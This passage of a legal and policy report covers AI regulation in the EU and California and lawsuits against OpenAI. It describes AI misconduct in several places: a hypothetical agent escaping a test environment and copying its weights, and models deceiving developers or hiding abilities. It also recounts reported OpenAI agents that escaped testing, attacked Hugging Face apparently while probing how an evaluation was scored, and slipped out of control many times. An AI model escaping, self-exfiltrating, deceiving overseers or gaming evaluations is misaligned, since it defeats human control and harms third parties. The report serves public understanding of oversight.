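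The AI Office would enforce the ban because the same company made both the model and the chatbot. If another firm had built the chatbot on a licensed model, a national authority would usually enforce it. The maximum fine is 7% of turnover, which is €1.4 billion here. The company's lawyers might argue for 3%, because the amended text also applies that lower scale to a breach of "any applicable provision", but the Act sets a specific, higher scale for Article 5. The AI Office can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, about €2.7 million here, for each day the company fails to obey an order. The Act probably does not cover the user, because its definition of a deployer excludes purely personal activity, so any case against him would have to be brought under national criminal law.

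The ban is also limited to depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit acts. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini falls outside it, as would an unknown share of the Grok images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted.

Now suppose the same model, while working as an agent in a security test at the company, breaks out of the isolated test environment and copies its weights to a server elsewhere. Article 55 requires the company to assess and reduce this kind of risk, secure the model, and report serious incidents. The Code's security rules count AI models among the "insider threats" that a developer must guard against. A signatory has five days from learning of the escape to send the AI Office a first report, which must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final version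 within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The AI Office is again the enforcer, but the maximum fine over an agent's escape is 3% of turnover, or €600 million, which is less than half the maximum for a sexual deepfake. The fines differ because Article 5 forbids a product, while Article 55 regulates a process. Under Article 55, an escape is not in itself a violation if the company assessed the risk properly, took suitable precautions and reported what happened. For a very dangerous model, the fine may matter less than the Commission's power to order the provider to restrict the model or take it off the market.

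If the agent tries to escape and fails, the Code treats the event as a near miss. The company has to update its risk report if the attempt undermines its earlier reasoning, but the five-day deadline does not apply.

The reporting rules are the best example of a shared duty in the Act. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model contributed. A single death like Adam Raine's would qualify. The rules do not provide compensation, which is left to national courts and the EU's separate directive on product liability.

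### Models that never leave the company

The escape in this example happened after the model's release. If it had happened before, the company could have cited Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Act's general scope also depends on a model being placed on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act covers companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union." Recital 97 exempts a provider from the model rules when it uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

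Other texts support the opposite view. Recital 114 expects providers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. The European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that a company must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues is more explicit. It covers development before a model goes on sale, and it requires a finding that the risk is acceptable before a company uses the model itself or releases it.

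These texts fit together reasonably well if the company intends to sell the model in Europe. It must then assess the risks while it is building the model, although its full report can wait until launch. A model that the company never sells is harder to bring within the Act. For example, the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and its owner might keep it in an American data center and use it only to design better models. One could argue that recital 97 offers no exemption because this work is essential to the company's products, but the owner could answer that it has placed nothing on the EU market. The Code cannot by itself bring such a model within the Act, because a voluntary document cannot extend the scope of a statute.

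The AI Office might still learn of such a model indirectly. When the company releases a different product, its report must describe how it plans to develop that product over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. This would give regulators a clue that a powerful internal system existed, but no clear right to test or stop it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus began as a Commission proposal of November 2025 to simplify the Act. Its largest effect was to delay the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They now start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The reason given in the regulation is that technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had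 expected. Providers of generators on the market before August 2, 2026, got four more months, until December 2, to add machine-readable marks to the output.

The same regulation added the ban on sexual deepfakes and a parallel ban on child sexual abuse material. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Grok on X is one example. The AI Office can inspect these companies' premises and seal their records. These changes move the EU towards a single regulator for both kinds of harm.

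The amendments did not change Articles 51 to 55, so the EU postponed protection against biased hiring software while the duties on catastrophic risk stayed on schedule. The difference had practical causes, though it might look like confirmation to people who fear that superintelligence distracts legislators from present harms. The rules for high-risk systems need technical standards for many kinds of product and authorities in 27 countries, whereas for catastrophic risk a handful of companies and one office in Brussels can start with a code of practice.

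### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies have had to follow the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish them. Since August 2, 2026, it can demand information, gain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, impose fines, and restrict or recall a model. According to its guidance, the Commission plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and in one important way "nothing changes in August." In its August 3 statement, the Commission announced no formal case against a model provider, but it opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for complaints about the systems that the AI Office supervises.

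The most prominent EU case about generative AI falls under the Digital Services Act, an older law that regulates online platforms. In January 2026, the Commission used it to open a formal investigation of X over Grok's images (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The AI Act was of little use because it contained no ban on such images at the time, and the Commission could not yet enforce its rules for the model that generated them.

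The Code of Practice matters because it turns the short Article 55 into specific tasks. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have accepted all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear on the list.

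A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, and the Digital Omnibus describes codes of this type as having "limited legal effect".

### Too slow, too broad or too weak

Critics complain that the Act is slow, and its timeline supports them. The Commission gained its first power to fine a model provider more than five years after it proposed the Act. Models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the high-risk rules will start to apply around the time that AI surpasses the best human researchers. Defenders can reply that the top layer, at least, does not need a new statute every time the technology changes.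 In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the group that drafted the safety chapter called for regular reviews and emergency updates, though an update helps only if the companies accept it.

Industry groups object to the breadth of the rules. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* reports that CCIA Europe, which represents large and mostly American technology companies, called the burden of the Code disproportionate. The drafters reply that they wrote the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. This is convincing for that chapter, because those providers are among the richest companies in the world. But it doesn't address the burden on a small firm that sells hiring software, and the EU itself has conceded that the burden of the rules for high-risk systems was too heavy.

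Other critics think the Act is too weak on the most advanced systems, and worry more about its enforcement than its text. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident. SaferAI and other organizations urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve." In July 2026, days before those powers began, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, described Europe's response as silence.

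Staffing is the most concrete constraint. The AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Even if everyone in the compliance and safety teams supervised these models, the office would have less than half that number. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

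The Commission defends its gentler approach by saying that dialogue has already led providers to improve how they assess and reduce risks, and that it can use its other powers if dialogue fails. This defense has some merit. A regulator with a few dozen specialists learns more from companies that cooperate than from companies preparing for court, and the safety of an unreleased model depends heavily on what its developer chooses to share. But dialogue works better when companies believe they could be fined, and political pressure makes that threat less credible. When the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with consequences. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement, a period that ends in early February 2027, to set the tone for years.

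## California: separate statutes for separate harms

California's legislature writes a separate statute for each AI problem instead of one general act, as Curl and Rozenshtein expect legislatures to do. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws enacted in 2025. Companion chatbots, fake nude photographs and models that might help someone build a weapon each fall under a different law, with different enforcers and penalties. These laws also matter outside the state because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California.

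### Laws on present harms

| Statute | Main duty | Who enforces it | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (2025), companion chatbots | Keep a protocol against suicidal content, and protect minors | Anyone the violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| AB 621 (2025), sexual deepfakes | Do not make, share or knowingly help to spread them | Victims and public prosecutors | Up to $250,000 for a victim if the defendant acted with malice |
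| SB 926 (2024), sexual deepfakes | Do not create and distribute one that causes serious distress | Criminal prosecutors | Usually up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine |
| AB 2013 (2024), training data | Publish a summary of the data used | None named; probably public prosecutors, under the state's unfair competition law | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under that law |
| SB 942 (2024), AI labels | Mark synthetic images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | The Attorney General and local government lawyers | $5,000 per violation per day |

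SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service or technical help. It probably covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, though a company could argue otherwise. The operator's protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, more than eight months after Adam Raine died. A family in his parents' position can now point to a specific duty, whereas earlier plaintiffs had to rely on general negligence principles.

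AB 621 took effect on the same day, the second day of the flood of Grok images that Conger and colleagues counted. It extends liability to companies that knowingly help spread sexual deepfakes, including suppliers that keep serving a deepfake site after a warning. SB 926 punishes the person who creates and distributes the image. In Virginia's lawsuit, the state blames the product, while Grok's developer blames the users. California's two statutes can reach both the developer and the users if a prosecutor or victim can prove what the company knew.

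The laws on training data and labels rely on disclosure. The training-data duty covers generative systems released since January 1, 2022, and applies again after each substantial modification, according to a later bill's official digest, published by CalMatters. The labeling law covers systems with more than a million monthly users but does not apply to text. None of the five statutes requires a chatbot to give voters the right registration deadline. Federal courts blocked California's laws restricting deceptive election deepfakes, but the rulings did not invalidate the state's other AI statutes. This is an advantage of having separate laws, and it fits Kolt's advice to combine protections that are unlikely to fail together.

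### A lighter law on catastrophic risk

California's statute on catastrophic risk is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It grew out of SB 1047, a bill that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting among other things that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

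Newsom then convened a group of experts. Their study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on the motto "trust but verify". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 (2025) called the bill much narrower than SB 1047 and said it was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented it as a blueprint for other states. SB 53 uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to it.

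AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the statute, which divides companies into two groups. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties and all the fines apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory that worked directly toward superintelligence and sold nothing in the meantime would have only the lighter duties, however dangerous its model was.

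The law defines catastrophic risk by both the size and the cause of the harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and the model must contribute to it in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
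- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Loss of control thus appears in the binding text, whereas the EU addresses it only in a recital and a voluntary code. The damage figure excludes falls in share prices, and the definition excludes dangerous information already publicly available in much the same form. The definition also doesn't cover discrimination, deepfakes or suicide, which the statutes in the table address instead.

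### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous, the protection of unreleased model weights and the use of outside evaluators. The law doesn't set that level or say which precautions are enough, but it requires the developer to follow its own framework, which makes voluntary commitments legally binding. The developer can change the framework but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

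Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers need to include little more than the model's intended uses, its supported languages and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Companies can withhold trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

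SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that stay inside the company. A model counts as a frontier model once someone has trained it with enough computation, even if it never goes on sale. The framework must address risks from internal use, such as a model evading the company's oversight. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law would therefore cover a superhuman AI researcher that worked only on its owner's next model, but the office could not order the owner to stop using it.

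The rules on incidents are narrower. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm caused when a catastrophic risk materializes; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. One death is enough in the first and third cases, but a chatbot that encourages a suicide fits none of the four unless a court reads "loss of control" broadly.

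In Europe, a signatory of the Code of Practice would have five days to file a first report on the agent that escaped from a security test and copied its weights to another server. In California, the developer would have no duty to report the escape, because the model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the threshold. SB 53 only encourages reports about smaller models. Even if the model were above the threshold, the developer would have to report the escape only if someone was hurt or the model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

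OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked California to strengthen the law after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow scope to late amendments. An engineer in another department who discovered a dangerous result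 would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports that a company has broken the law but is of limited help when a danger involves no violation.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. For a company that just meets the revenue test, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with 3% under the comparable part of the EU's Act. Even several penalties would matter little to a company with tens of billions in revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity and about private or state lawsuits that use the published documents as evidence.

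### Trust without much verification

The most detailed defense of this design is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer. It starts from an "evidence dilemma" much like the Collingridge dilemma Kolt describes, in which legislators risk acting too early or too late. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose their reasons, and public bodies check their claims.

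Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but think that this checking needs work. They argue that California needs more people and organizations able to evaluate models, and that it has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list recursive self-improvement among the problems the state still has to address. Their criticism is notable because they are sympathetic to the law and some of them have close ties to the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, co-led the group behind the 2025 report and has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

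*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is harsher. It objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports this objection. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators but need not pass an audit, and the Office of Emergency Services gets no power to test models. The law's quarterly summaries may still be useful, because they show regulators what a company thought before anything went wrong.

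SB 53 is also weak on recursive self-improvement. It requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but AI that speeds up research does not by itself kill anyone or destroy property. A company could comply while the pace of its research doubled repeatedly, as long as it concluded each time that no single incident was likely to reach the law's thresholds for harm.

### The accusation against OpenAI

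A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it is to enforce a standard that the company wrote itself. OpenAI released the model in early February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework called for special safeguards at this level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, saying the company did not appear to have these safeguards in place at the release.

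OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts agreed. But the company called the wording of its framework ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another group that campaigns for AI safety laws, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

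The ambiguity may not protect OpenAI completely. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The Attorney General would still have to convince a court that the Midas Project's reading was correct. In the longer run, the case gives every developer a reason to write vaguer promises, which commit it to less and are harder to violate. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made a similar point when he called the alleged violation embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets".

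The Attorney General's Office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release seems to have become public since.

### Frontier models below the threshold

All these duties rely on a threshold of 10^26 operations to separate frontier models from the rest, but new evidence from a developer suggests that this is not a good dividing line. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) revealed on December 4 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably fewer, and outsiders had generally overestimated the amounts.

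SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. This later training could in principle push a model over the threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation would need another 6.4 × 10^25 operations to reach it, almost 1.8 times as much computation as its original run used.

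The counting rule makes no difference for the Claude models because Anthropic's figures already include the later training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified this on social media. Developers' use of large models to produce training material for smaller ones could matter more than the counting rule, because SB 53 does not plainly count the computation behind the large model towards the smaller one's total.

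SB 53 could still apply to Anthropic despite this finding. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the finding covers only "most" models, so the biggest ones, Fable and Mythos, could have used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer. But the safety framework, transparency reports and incident deadlines apply only to its frontier models, so a capable Claude model below that threshold could be exempt from all three. The whistleblower rules, however, cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes.

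IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that McCandlish also said relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Outsiders cannot easily check this because AI companies usually keep their training figures secret, and McCandlish conceded that Anthropic does not know its rivals' numbers. The secrecy also means a regulator cannot easily tell whether a company has wrongly treated a model as outside the law.

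When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25, the EU's figure. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. This makes the proposal look less self-serving, although a company with a large compliance staff can take on new duties more easily than a small rival.

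David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, raised that objection, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He warned that the lower figure would impose costs on smaller developers and noted that it is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the comparison, since most of Anthropic's recent models used less than a tenth of 10^27 operations. The concern about small companies is reasonable, but legislators can address it with a revenue test like the one in SB 53.

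A lower threshold would help only temporarily, because better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any later training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks ability more closely than computation does, but it doesn't reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science and programming.

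By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions to keep up with the frontier. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. The department cannot change the threshold, whereas the European Commission can both change its own threshold and designate individual models below it.

### New York and Illinois

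New York and Illinois have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three states, finds that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers this the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office for AI developers inside the state's financial regulator and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office may be the most important difference, since California's SB 53 assigned the work it created to an agency that mainly handles earthquakes, floods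 and fires. The Illinois law has the same three main elements, and Singer and colleagues trace both laws to California's example.

### Bills on recursive self-improvement

On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced several bills that go much further than SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the two main bills and says the ASSURE Act (AB 1) would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

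Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, directly addresses recursive self-improvement. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes two mechanisms that would apply from April 1, 2027, to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The first would cap the share of its computing power that the developer may use for frontier AI research. The second would impose a waiting period after each change to a frontier model's weights. During this period, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but not to automate frontier research.

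Suppose the waiting period were 60 days and a company finished a model on May 1. Customers could use it immediately, but the company's own researchers could not use it to develop its successor until the end of June. Regulation of new products usually protects the public first. Restricting internal use first makes sense if the main danger is a company rapidly using each model to build the next, because the waiting period would give people time to examine each new model before it was used that way.

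The cap on computing power is easier to outgrow. If the cap were 50%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 50,000 for research, and 100,000 after doubling its stock. Mowshowitz notes that the bill could also lead to limits on the speed of progress, or on ability itself, which the government would adjust over time. Those limits would be harder to outgrow, but setting them would be more difficult because officials would need a reliable measure of ability.

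Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, want it to pass because they think it could meaningfully slow development. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively, but now considers the danger urgent enough to take that risk. Neither bill is law yet. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

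## Lawsuits under general law: chatbot injuries and an attack by AI agents

Much of the law that American courts apply to AI was not written specifically for it. Product liability developed through cases about cars, drugs and power tools, and public nuisance is centuries older. In 2026 plaintiffs used both against OpenAI, over suicides and over software agents that had broken into another company. These doctrines can cover harms that no legislature foresaw, but until a judge decides, nobody knows how they apply to software that writes its own sentences and chooses its own actions.

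### Chatbots as defective products

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI have followed, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

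Both families rely heavily on product liability. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. If OpenAI's system did flag Adam's messages, as the Raines allege, a chatbot that acted on those flags looks feasible. OpenAI could answer that ending the conversation might leave a suicidal user more alone.

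A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning about a risk that the maker knew of and ordinary users would not recognize. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but fewer know that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, which OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued.

Causation is usually harder to prove than the defect. Courts long treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal chain between the defendant's conduct and the death, though they make exceptions, such as when the defendant could have foreseen it. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for years, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The terms-of-use argument is the weakest, because a manufacturer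 must allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a distressed teenager might get around a filter.

Causation is harder to prove in some cases than in others. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice made him delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors can testify about whether earlier treatment would have prevented it. They have less evidence to work with in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, where the plaintiff was already ill and a court must separate the chatbot's effects from those of the illness.

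Lawsuits can also involve injuries caused directly by another person's crime. One woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A duty to warn would require the company to alert strangers to a dangerous user, which is much more demanding than putting a warning on a product. Courts have imposed this duty on psychotherapists but rarely on anyone else.

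### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words and its users' right to receive them. In May 2025 the federal judge in *Garcia*, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about alleged design defects, such as poor age checks, but not for claims about the ideas a chatbot expressed. Her ruling does not bind other courts. Garcia and the companies told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

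When the harm comes from bad advice, it is hard to separate a product's design from the ideas it conveys. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher was not liable. OpenAI could argue that the pastor's case is similar. The pastor could answer that a book gives every reader the same text, whereas ChatGPT composed its advice for him.

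Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It remains a strong defense for platforms. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a September 2026 ruling in a case where the plaintiffs accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe when it contained many cryptocurrency scams. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims, but let the plaintiffs revise them.

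OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defense in *Raine*, even though ChatGPT produces its own sentences, unlike the scam apps, which were written by other people. OpenAI could argue that a language model only recombines what others have written, but under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information is its provider. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

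### The attorneys general

A state can avoid much of the dispute over causation by suing for deception. Under consumer protection law, it can win penalties by showing that a company misled the public about safety, without proving that the product caused a particular death.

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also wants to hold Altman personally liable. On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence.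 OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers.

These cases could become expensive. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

The states also want to use the same lawsuits against the risks of superintelligence. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the eight states seek an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. In September, Florida asked its judge to bar the company from developing any new model without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Such orders will be hard to get on a deception claim, because a court normally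 fits the remedy to the wrong. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge can make it correct its advertising or change the chatbot. A ban on research models that no customer has used would need another justification.

### The attack on Hugging Face

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had a more direct justification for suing OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing experimental models as agents in an environment that should have isolated them from the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a summary of the state's allegations, around 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, carrying out roughly 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days. METR,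 which investigated independently, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI says it discovered what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Attorney General Sunday of Pennsylvania and a coalition of other states demanded information from OpenAI in August. California Attorney General Bonta sued the company on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists further targets of OpenAI's agents, including foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own critical systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

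That number is hard to interpret because some of the incidents may have been as serious as the July attack and others brief and harmless. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give full details and has answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

He also rejects the idea that the agents simply went "rogue". He calls the attack entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed the safeguards it uses in public versions, and failed to monitor them properly. By this argument, the company is responsible whatever the agents were trying to do.

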